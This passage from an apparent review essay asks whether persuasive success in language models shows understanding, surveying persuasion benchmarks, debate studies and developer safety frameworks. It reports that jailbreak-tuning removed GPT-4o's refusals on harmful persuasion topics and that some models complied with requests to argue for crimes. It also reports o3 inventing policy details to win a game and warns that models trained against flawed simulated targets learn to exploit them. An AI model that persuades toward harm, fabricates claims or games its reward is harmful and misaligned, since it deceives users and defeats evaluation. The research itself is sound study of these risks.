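| Ordinary model | 65 | 0.145 | 2nd |
| Ordinary model shown the network | 64 | 0.145 | 1st |

The Bayesian target scored clearly highest for human-likeness, but a language model assigned those scores after reading the conversations and the ratings, so they are open to the same doubts as ratings of persuasiveness. The second column gives a more direct test, comparing each target's beliefs at the end of a conversation with those of a real person who had started from similar beliefs. The three simulations had almost the same error, and the final beliefs of another real person with similar starting beliefs were no closer. Moore and colleagues treat this comparison, which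 covered a single claim, as a pilot.

The last column gives the strongest evidence against using ordinary simulated targets. One of the six persuaders was a trivial program that only repeated, every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. The other five were leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. With ordinary targets, the repeating program beat at least four of the five models. In one case, GPT-5's arguments moved an ordinary target by less than 1 point out of 100, while repetition moved it by 89.

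Nobody thinks a program that always outputs the same sentence understands the subject or the listener. If such a program scores as well as a leading model on a test, the likelihood ratio for success is about 1 or lower, so a high score on that test is no evidence of understanding.

The models in the study that Hedrih describes rarely gave in to repetition, but they were answering factual questions as themselves. An ordinary model in PersuasionTrace was playing a person with an opinion, and it may have treated the repeated sentence as a hint about how the role-play should go.

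Ordinary targets can also respond more to one side of an argument than the other. The researchers had GPT-5 argue for and against letting felons vote again, each time starting the target at the opposite extreme. The ordinary model given the network moved by 92 points when GPT-5 argued in favour and not at all when it argued against. Of the three targets, the Bayesian one responded most evenly to the two sides on average. But someone has to build a new network for each claim, and the Bayesian target leaves out influences such as trust and threats to a person's identity. An accurate target matters even more if developers use it in training, because a model rewarded for moving a flawed target will learn to exploit its flaws.

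### Whether automated tests agree

Dementaviciute and colleagues took nine published automated tests, adapted them to use the same simulated target and the same judge wherever they needed one, and ran them on 15 models. They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions in two rankings and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation was only 0.25. With 15 models, a model's positions on two tests therefore typically differ by about five places. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

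Random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each of the eight tests gave similar rankings when the researchers split its questions in half. Changing the simulated target from GPT-4.1-mini to a Claude model also left the rankings on two tests mostly unchanged. Rankings in PersuasionTrace did depend on the target, but the two results may not conflict, because GPT-4.1-mini and the Claude model are both ordinary language models and may share the same weaknesses.

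General ability explains some of the agreement there was between the persuasion tests. The researchers also gave every model one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. The combined results correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the adapted Persuade Me If You Can test, more closely than any other persuasion test did. A high score on that test may mostly reflect general ability. Someone who counts varied success as a kind of understanding might welcome this, but would learn little from the persuasion test beyond what the two ability tests had already shown.

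Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of open, reasoned persuasion, and among the bottom two on all three of the stable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay, and the researchers scored refusals as zero. Less obvious refusals also lowered scores. In a test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

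Leaving out the direct refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores reflect both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to. A low score on a manipulation test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the understanding that manipulation requires.

### Counting attempts

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval directly measures whether a model will try to persuade a simulated user of a statement when told to, regardless of whether the user changes their mind. The simulated user starts out disagreeing, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. A separate evaluator model reads the conversation and classifies the tested model's latest message as an attempt if its apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes or intends to do.

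The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories. They range from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, through conspiracy theories to serious crimes. The test counts attempts to persuade, so it can include the crimes without exposing anyone to the arguments, and it doesn't rely on a simulated listener's change of mind. Kowal and colleagues argue that failed attempts still matter, because a message that fails with one listener may work on someone more vulnerable, and at scale even a tiny success rate could do serious harm.

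Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) summarise the first results in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. Leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with a serious crime, but many complied when asked to persuade somebody else to commit it. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in around 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. The researchers told Google about their findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions.

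That improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made close to no attempts on the most harmful topics. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers switched it from low to high reasoning effort, which made it work through more intermediate text before answering. Such large differences between versions and settings suggest that willingness to persuade depends on choices developers make in post-training, and that results for one version do not reliably predict results for the next.

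Refusals have also occurred in experiments with people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories.

Counting attempts gives a feeble attempt the same weight as a brilliant one. The test also measures only what a model does when told to persuade. A model that never obeys such an instruction might still influence people who ask it for ordinary advice.

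### Persuasion without instructions

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions and had five models answer simulated users. For comparison, they also ran conversations in which they instructed the models to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then searched the replies for 40 techniques, such as appeals to logic, encouragement and threats.

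Although the models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human comments. People used negative emotion and personal testimony more than the models did.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. If giving a reason counts as a persuasive technique, almost any helpful explanation will contain one, while a short joke on Reddit may contain none. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades. Their audit describes how models usually answer questions, without establishing that the models are trying to change anyone's mind.

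The comparison with deliberate persuasion is more informative. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals became more common, and the share of replies that prompted the user to reflect fell from about 21% to about 4%. The models apparently did less to help users think a question through and pushed harder for an answer.

### Safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks differ on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it through other means, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour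 systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

Google's threshold concerns effects on people, so simulated targets and counts of attempts can't settle whether a model has reached it. According to Kowal and colleagues, the company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. They object that the average odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, and that the study was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

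The objection is a good one. Suppose a study estimates that a new model's odds of changing a belief are twice the old model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 5. The result is not statistically significant, but it is more compatible with a fivefold increase in the odds than with a halving. A developer that took it as a sign of safety would be mistaking a lack of data for evidence that the new model is no more persuasive.

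Developers also have to decide how to score refusals. Counting them as failures is reasonable when estimating what a model will do as released. But to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for dangerous ability, developers need its score on the attempts it does make, because safeguards can fail. GPT-4o originally refused 10% to 40% of requests on the most harmful topics. After Kowal and colleagues retrained it on harmful examples, a method known as jailbreak-tuning, it refused almost none.

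## The view that persuading does not need understanding

Some researchers accept that language models persuade people but think this reveals little about what the models understand, because they see persuading and understanding as separate abilities. This view is more modest than the stochastic-parrot critique, because its holders have to show only that a system could persuade people without understanding what it was saying, not that models understand nothing.

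### Rhetoric without knowledge

Plato explored the idea in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, tells Socrates that he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and talked them into treatments they had refused. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as physician, the orator would win. Socrates replies that this works only on an audience that knows no medicine. The orator, he says, doesn't need to know anything about health, only a way to make ignorant people think he knows more than the experts.

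Socrates also distinguishes teaching, which gives people knowledge, from oratory, which gives them only belief. He calls oratory a knack, like cookery, because orators learn from experience what pleases a crowd and cannot explain why it works. Critics describe language models in much the same way. But Gorgias's success with the patients also depended on his brother, who knew which treatment they needed. A model may likewise pass on knowledge that human writers put into its training text.

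A modern version of the argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that a chatbot's false statements are bullshit and not lies, because a program built to produce humanlike text has no concern for truth.

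Frankfurt's distinction, however, is about whether speakers care if what they say is true, not whether they understand it. A copywriter may know how a slimming pill works and still write the advert without caring whether it is accurate. Even if chatbots are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, they could still understand what they are saying.

The disputed claim is that a system could persuade people on many subjects, in live conversation, without the understanding that a human persuader would need. A weaker claim, that something without understanding can persuade, is easy to support. For example, a leaflet may convince someone to have a flu vaccination, although the leaflet itself understands nothing. But the person who wrote it did understand, and a leaflet cannot answer a reader who objects.

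Researchers could show that persuading does not need understanding by finding one system that clearly persuades people in conversations but fails a fair test of whether it understands those conversations. Neurologists separate abilities in a similar way. After some strokes, people speak fluently but have great trouble understanding speech, while after others they understand most of what they hear but can barely speak. This shows that neither ability depends entirely on the other.

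Even if a system clearly persuaded people without understanding what it was saying, persuasive success would still be some evidence of understanding, as long as systems that do understand succeed more often than systems that don't.

### Debates between people and models

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, looked for such a case in informal debates because success in them is supposed to depend on reading the situation, for instance by noticing which kinds of argument an opponent will listen to. Participants picked their own topics, preferably ones on which they had strong opinions. The topics ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether Britain should legalise cannabis. None of the participants was a professional debater, and all knew they were arguing with a model.

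In 10 of the 51 debates, a person debated ChatGPT. In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which also had a set of debating rules in its instructions. In the other 13, two models debated each other under the rules. The rules, which Yuan and other researchers originally designed for teaching, list the moves a debater can make, such as asserting a claim, challenging the opponent to justify one, or demanding that the opponent resolve a contradiction. Before each reply, the model wrote an assessment of the other side's position and strategy, and then chose its own. It had to concede if it ran out of arguments.

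The table compares the debates that involved a person. The 2025 preprint gives two sets of figures for who won.

| Measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 Turbo with rules |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their position had changed | 3% | 11% |
| Average rating of the model's persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Debates in which the person conceded | 1 of 10 | 10 of 28 |
| Debates the person won, according to annotators (first account) | 30% | 44% |
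| Debates the person won, according to annotators (second account) | 50% | 29% |

These numbers are weak evidence of persuasion. The 11% is three people out of 28. The 3% cannot be a share of ten debates, since one person would be 10%. De Wynter and Yuan also had no control group and relied on people's own reports of whether they had changed their minds. The two accounts of who won contradict each other, so they cannot show whether the rules made the model a better debater.

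Ten people conceded to the model with the rules, but only about three said their position had changed, so people can apparently concede an argument without changing their minds.

De Wynter and Yuan also tested the debates on an audience. They played the transcripts to three groups of five listeners as audio, in two similar male voices, so that the models' polished writing would not influence anyone. Listeners who did not know that AI was involved reported a change of position 62.0% of the time. The rate was 34.1% among those who knew at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 34.9% among those who knew which speakers were AIs.

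Listeners in the audience changed their minds more often, but the results don't show that the models caused this. Listeners heard both sides, so some may have moved towards the human speaker. The groups were also tiny. The unaware group had only five listeners, and its rate would still have been about 60% if two of them had changed their minds after every debate and the other three only as often as the aware listeners did.

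### Testing comprehension of the debates

De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models could analyse the same debates. Five professional annotators, who did not know that models had taken part, first picked out the arguments in the transcripts. They gave each argument separate scores from 0 to 2 for whether the speaker had given reasons, whether these were consistent, relevant and supportive of the claim, how convincing the argument was, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. They then rated the argument's strength from −2 to 2 and named the winner of each debate. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 did the same task.

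The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa. Ordinary Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, treats all disagreements alike. But if an annotator answers 2, a model that answers 1 is closer than a model that answers 0. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between the two raters' labels. D_e is the average distance expected if both raters used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels at random. The distance can be the number of steps between two labels, though many researchers square it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

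Suppose two raters each use the labels 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and disagree on 32 of 100 arguments. If they labelled at random, their labels would differ by 8/9 of a step on average. If every disagreement is by one step, D_o is 0.32 and κ_w is 1 − 0.32/(8/9) = 0.64. If every disagreement is by two steps, D_o is 0.64 and κ_w falls to 0.28. Ordinary kappa would be 0.52 in both cases.

Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. If annotators score 90 out of 100 arguments as 2 and the rest as 0, a model that always answers 2 agrees with them 90% of the time, but its weighted kappa is 0. De Wynter and Yuan found that the models tended to overuse a single label.

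The annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.86 on the questions about arguments, but only 0.41 on who had won. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to about 0.6. GPT-4o had the highest score on every question, with one of two sets of instructions.

| Question | Highest weighted kappa of any model |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
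| Are they relevant? | 0.61 |
| Do they support the claim? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Has the speaker dealt with counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
| Who won the debate? | 0.49 |

The models' verdicts were also less coherent than the annotators'. In 73% of debates, the annotators chose as winner the speaker to whom they had given more points. The models did so in 55% of debates on average, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 each did so in little more than a third. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, while the models hardly ever called one.

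The preprint concludes that an agent can debate convincingly without knowing what it is talking about. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), a paper on how models should argue with people, takes a similar position and cites studies in which models did not reason through arguments and gave explanations that did not match how they had reached their answers.

De Wynter and Yuan (2026) are more cautious in the version they published in July. They report a disconnect between the models' debating skill and their comprehension, and ask whether an agent that debates convincingly has to show that it knows what it is talking about.

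### What low agreement shows

The more cautious wording is justified because GPT-4 Turbo argued with people, while four other models were tested on labelling the arguments. De Wynter and Yuan sensibly separated these roles to stop a model from favouring its own writing. But this means the experiment doesn't show that any one system both persuaded people and failed to understand the debate.

The researchers did not give the test to the people who had debated. The human standard came from professional annotators, who had done a trial round and whose comments had helped improve the instructions. A person who had just argued well about cats and dogs might also struggle to label every premise as the professionals did. If so, by the same reasoning, human debaters would not understand their own debates.

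Low agreement can have causes other than poor comprehension. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, for example, often failed to answer in the requested format. Models can also disagree with people because they score more strictly. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models with human raters on more than 600 debate speeches and found that the strongest models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores.

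Weighted kappa penalises a strict judge heavily. If people give speeches 2, 3, 4 and 5 points equally often, and a model gives every speech one point less, the two rankings are identical. But D_o is 1 and D_e is 1.5, so weighted kappa is only 0.33.

The models were hardly worse than the annotators at judging who won. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators' majority verdict at 0.49, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.41. The comparison slightly favours the model, because a majority verdict is less erratic than any one person's. Still, a model cannot be expected to reproduce a judgement on which people disagree.

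Labelling arguments is also only one kind of task, so it tests only part of what people mean by understanding. BERT could do well on a reasoning test by using shortcuts, and a system that fails a comprehension test may still understand a good deal that the test does not measure.

The four models are also old. Newer ones have written computer-checked proofs, so it is no longer plausible that language models in general cannot tell whether a claim has support. Informal debate is harder in some ways, because speakers leave premises unstated that listeners have to guess, but difficulty with unstated premises is a much narrower limitation than the one the preprint describes.

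### Seeming persuasive and winning by the rules

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive debaters seemed to readers with how often the same debaters won under formal rules.

Their debating platform, PERSUASIO, is based on a theory of argument by the computer scientist Henry Prakken. The software treats each sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, questioning a claim, conceding, or retracting. It also records the statements each speaker is committed to. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If nobody has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

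The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine versions of three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had three versions: a plain one, a team of cooperating agents that drafted and selected replies, and the same kind of team with access to a database of political arguments. The debaters held 192 debates about the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and in 144 of them both sides were models.

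The researchers then asked 3,234 people to compare excerpts from different debates and choose the more persuasive speaker, which produced 9,702 judgements. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into one ranking and the formal results into another. The table gives some of the positions, with averages calculated from the full rankings.

| Debater | Perceived persuasiveness | Formal results |
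|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, agents and database | 1st | 13th |
| Grok 3, agents and database | 2nd | 14th |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3rd | 4th |
| Mistral Medium, plain | 8th | 2nd |
| Student 10 | 15th | 1st |
| Student 9 | 22nd | 10th |
| Average position of the nine model versions | 5 | 8 |
| Average position of the 13 students | 16 | 14 |

All nine model versions ranked above every student for perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student came first and five students were in the published top ten (six according to the paper's text). Each of the three models seemed most persuasive with access to the database, but GPT-4o and Grok 3 had their worst formal results with it.

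Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing rigorously, and that people show the opposite pattern. The claim about models has some support, because their lead over the students was much smaller in the formal ranking. But the models still ranked higher on average. The best students were competitive with them, though most of the others were not.

The formal results are also a doubtful measure of logic. PERSUASIO does not check whether a speaker's reasons are true or whether they support the claim. A speaker loses by giving in, so someone who never gives in cannot lose, however bad their arguments. Each model had to decide whether it had been defeated, and models often abandon correct answers when a user objects. A model could therefore rank below a stubborn student because it is deferential. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this bias and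 suggest using an independent judge.

There are further reasons for caution about individual places in the rankings. The plain version of Mistral Medium came second without debating a person, and each student took part in only about six debates. The researchers did not test whether the differences between the two rankings were larger than chance would produce. Some students also said they were unfamiliar with the distinction between the left-wing and right-wing positions they had to defend.

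The ranking measures perceived persuasiveness in excerpts of only four turns, not belief change. Individual readers often disagreed, though groups of different ages, sexes and political leanings produced similar rankings overall.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that models argue poorly because they write one word at a time and cannot plan ahead. This is probably wrong as a general explanation, since there is evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. A tendency to give in under pressure would explain the formal results at least as well.

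### Debates against experienced speakers

Students with little interest in politics may be easy opponents. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by having Llama 3.1 405B debate 20 experienced debaters. They held 100 six-turn debates in the Oxford style, in which two sides argue for and against a motion and the audience decides who won. Five raters, who did not know who the speakers were, chose the winner of each debate and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

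The model won 51.2% of the verdicts and came sixth out of 21 debaters on average score. It generally did better than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality.

The model's scores for substance were no lower than those of experienced speakers, which counts against the idea that it won on style alone. This isn't decisive, because raters who have not checked the evidence may still give a clear and confident speaker generous marks for it. Belluzzo and colleagues also found that raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that was the model or a person.

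An Oxford-style debate has no rule that a speaker loses by conceding, so a deferential model is at less of a disadvantage than in PERSUASIO. This may partly explain why the model kept up with experienced debaters here, while several newer systems placed below students in the formal ranking. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether it does.

### Models as judges of arguments

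De Wynter and Yuan's case depends on the claim that models are bad at assessing arguments. Models have done better in other experiments, including one from before the preprint. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used debate records that included votes and information about the voters. They had models distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, predict people's positions from their beliefs and backgrounds, and work out which argument would appeal to a particular person. The models did about as well as people on these tasks, and the combined answers of several models were better than people's.

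This comparison is useful because people attempted the same tasks. If the models score 60% and people also score about 60%, the result is not evidence that the models understand less than people do.

Chen and colleagues found only slight agreement between models and the people who had posted on ChangeMyView, but the models' errors suggest that much of the disagreement came from where each model set its threshold for accepting a reply as persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected one in only 8.0%. GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected a reply in 30.9% of its judgements and wrongly accepted one in 13.4%. All eight models also accepted fewer replies when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an observer instead of playing the poster. Changing a model's role presumably does not change how well it understands a reply,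 so the agreement scores partly measure something other than understanding.

Results can depend just as strongly on how much help a model gets with the task. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, had four models read debates and rank the arguments by strength. The correct ranking came from a mathematical theory in which arguments gain strength from others that support them and lose it to others that attack them. For an argument a that has attackers but no supporters, the rule is:

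s(a) = w × (1 − s(b₁)) × (1 − s(b₂)) × …

Here w is the argument's initial strength, which the researchers set at 0.5 for every argument, and b₁, b₂, … are its attackers. Suppose someone argues for a flood wall because the river is rising, and an opponent replies that the measurements are faulty. If nobody answers the opponent, the reply keeps its strength of 0.5, and the original argument falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If someone then shows that the instruments were working, the reply falls to 0.25, and the original argument rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

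To reproduce this ranking, a model has to work out from the text alone which arguments attack or support which others. With a plain instruction, GPT-4o's ranking of short debates correlated at only 0.15 with the correct one. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers gave it three examples that worked out the relations between the arguments step by step, so the model was evidently capable of much more than the first result suggested. De Wynter and Yuan had also tried to improve GPT-4o's instructions, using an automatic method and a single transcript, but with little success.

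The help was less effective in long debates. On the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, GPT-4o's correlation with the correct ranking reached only 0.33. The theory is a limited standard, because every argument starts at the same strength and its content has no effect on the ranking. A model that ranked a juror's argument higher because the point was particularly good could therefore score lower.

Results with newer models are still uneven. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on factual questions from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance.

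Testing the same models on persuasion and on other abilities would give better evidence that persuading is a separate ability. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested models on solving puzzles, persuading, and vigilance against bad advice. It found that a model that is good at one is not necessarily good at the others, which supports the idea that a persuasive model may be weak elsewhere. But a model could fail to solve a puzzle, or follow bad advice, and still understand the arguments it uses to persuade people about vaccines or taxes.

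The models that now persuade people best are also very different from the ones in the debate experiments. GPT-4 Turbo changed few minds, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as that of the models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their study measured persuasion but not comprehension. A fair test of whether such models can persuade without understanding would require both the models and their human opponents to identify the premises and weak points of debates the models had just won.

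## Whether persuading needs a model of the listener

To pick the right argument, a persuader seems to need some idea of what the listener knows and cares about. Ordinary debates can't show whether a language model has such an idea, because a good stock argument may persuade listeners the model has misjudged. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore and colleagues used a game called MindGames, in which an argument that helps with one listener can backfire with another. It tests planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model of someone's mind to plan how to change it. The game is based partly on persuasion tasks for children but is hard enough to challenge adults.

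### The rules of MindGames

A persuader and a target exchange typed messages about three policy proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario the proposals concern AI, and each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four. Each player likes, dislikes or is indifferent to a rise in each attribute, and their preferences may differ. The persuader wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader wants.

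In Moore and colleagues' own example, the persuader wants A and the target initially prefers C. The target will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C reduces safety, which it dislikes. But B also speeds up development and raises public trust. If the target learns those two facts as well, it will choose B. Suppose a proposal gains a point for each known effect the target likes and loses one for each it dislikes. The scores might then be:

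| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts, at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Those five and the two useful facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Every game has this structure, so a persuader who says nothing loses, and so does one who says everything.

The researchers ran the game in two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and likes. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out. To win reliably, the persuader must realise that the target may know and want different things, ask about both, work out how each possible disclosure would change the target's choice, and stop before saying too much. Good arguments for A are not enough, because a target that dislikes fast development will count A's speed against it.

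A persuader could still win occasionally by luck. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are ruinous and five make no difference. If the persuader picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of never picking a ruinous fact. The bracket is the probability that both needed facts turn up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at about 7.5% when n = 6.

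### Games against a rational bot

In the first experiment, the target was a program that sent scripted replies. GPT-4o checked whether each message disclosed a fact or asked about the target's knowledge or preferences, and the program replied accordingly. It answered questions truthfully, accepted every fact it was given and ignored rhetoric, but it never volunteered information. The persuaders were 124 people and OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025 that writes intermediate text before it answers.

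In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of its games, which is no better than chance, and people won 29%. In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. People's results varied widely, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

In the hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the bot's knowledge and preferences and disclosed 2.5 facts, while the model asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one published game, o3 opened by praising A for speeding up AI progress and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. It didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message. When it learned that the bot disliked a rise in any of the three attributes, it tried to defend A by making up sizes for the effects. A person who won a game on education policy began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it disliked, and later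 pointed out that C would raise economic competitiveness, which this bot disliked, while A would lower it.

### Games against people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. The researchers gave them preferences to role-play and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those preferences. In the third, targets used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand, so a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about. The table gives the percentage of games won.

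| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |

Against human targets, o3 did far better than chance in both conditions. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed games but not in the hidden ones, where the difference between 51% and 34% could be luck.

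On average, the model asked its targets far fewer questions per hidden game than it had asked the bot, so it was not winning those games by finding out more about the targets.

| Target | Questions by o3 | Facts disclosed by o3 | Questions by people | Facts disclosed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Person playing a role | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person with their own preferences | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

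Moore and colleagues also worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden role-play games, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. The figure for human persuaders was also 2%, even though people had won 29% of their games against the bot itself. Apparently, people can plan their disclosures around a target's mental state, but they seldom do so when the target is another person.

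Human targets were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered information. Also, when two proposals scored the same, the bot always kept its original choice, whereas people were often willing to go along with the persuader. Judged by their assigned preferences, human targets almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of role-play games they chose better, so they were not simply making mistakes.

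Persuaders could also win in ways that the bot was designed to ignore. In one game about ocean energy, a target who was really concerned about marine life asked o3 how proposal B would help. The model described slow, shielded turbines and a fund that would spend 2% of revenue on restoring kelp and coral, and the target chose B. o3 had made up those details, since the scenario specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, the health of marine ecosystems and local income.

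The researchers excluded many games from the experiments with human targets. In the role-play experiment, they excluded 182 of 366 completed games because the target's initial choice did not fit the assigned preferences. In the third experiment, they excluded 224 of 370 for a similar reason, which left only 41 games with o3 as persuader. The 94% win rate is based on 17 wins in 18 games.

The targets made these initial choices before reading any messages, so the persuaders could not have caused the mismatches. But people who follow instructions carefully may react to arguments differently from those who don't. Putting the excluded games back creates another problem, because some of those targets may have wanted the persuader's proposal from the start. When the researchers put them back anyway, o3 still performed well above chance in the hidden games, but its improvement from 43% to 94% when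 it could see its targets' preferences was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that o3 can persuade people while asking them almost nothing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that knowing their preferences helped it.

### Whether o3 lacks a causal model

Moore and colleagues think people can build a causal model of the target, while o3 relies on associative theory of mind, which links cues to responses that usually work. When the screen lists the target's preferences, o3 can match them with the facts and mention the facts that favour A. Without the list, it makes general arguments.

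The hidden games against people support part of this reading, since o3 won many of them with messages that show little sign of planning around the target's mind. The claim that o3 has no causal model to plan with is harder to establish. The researchers concede that weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or trouble keeping track of who knows what could also explain its failure against the bot. Adults have causal models of other people, yet they lost 78% of games against the bot even with its preferences on the screen, so a player can evidently lose MindGames for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

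An earlier study with the same game gives a clue to what goes wrong. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3. With the standard instructions, the model won about 20% of the games in which it could not see the target's mind. Suggesting that it ask about the target's preferences did not help. But it won 60% when the researchers showed it a successful game, and 80% when they made it choose on every turn between asking and disclosing, about as often as when it could see the target's mind. Each of the improved scores comes from only 20 games, but such large gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

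So o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, but it rarely asked for them all unless the format prompted it to. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is itself part of theory of mind, and that people did it with the original instructions. This fairly describes a weakness in the model's normal behaviour, but a model that wins four games in five after a change of format probably knows a good deal about how information and preferences lead to choices. The same changes led GPT-4o and the Llama models to ask more questions but did not help them win, so those models must have had other difficulties.

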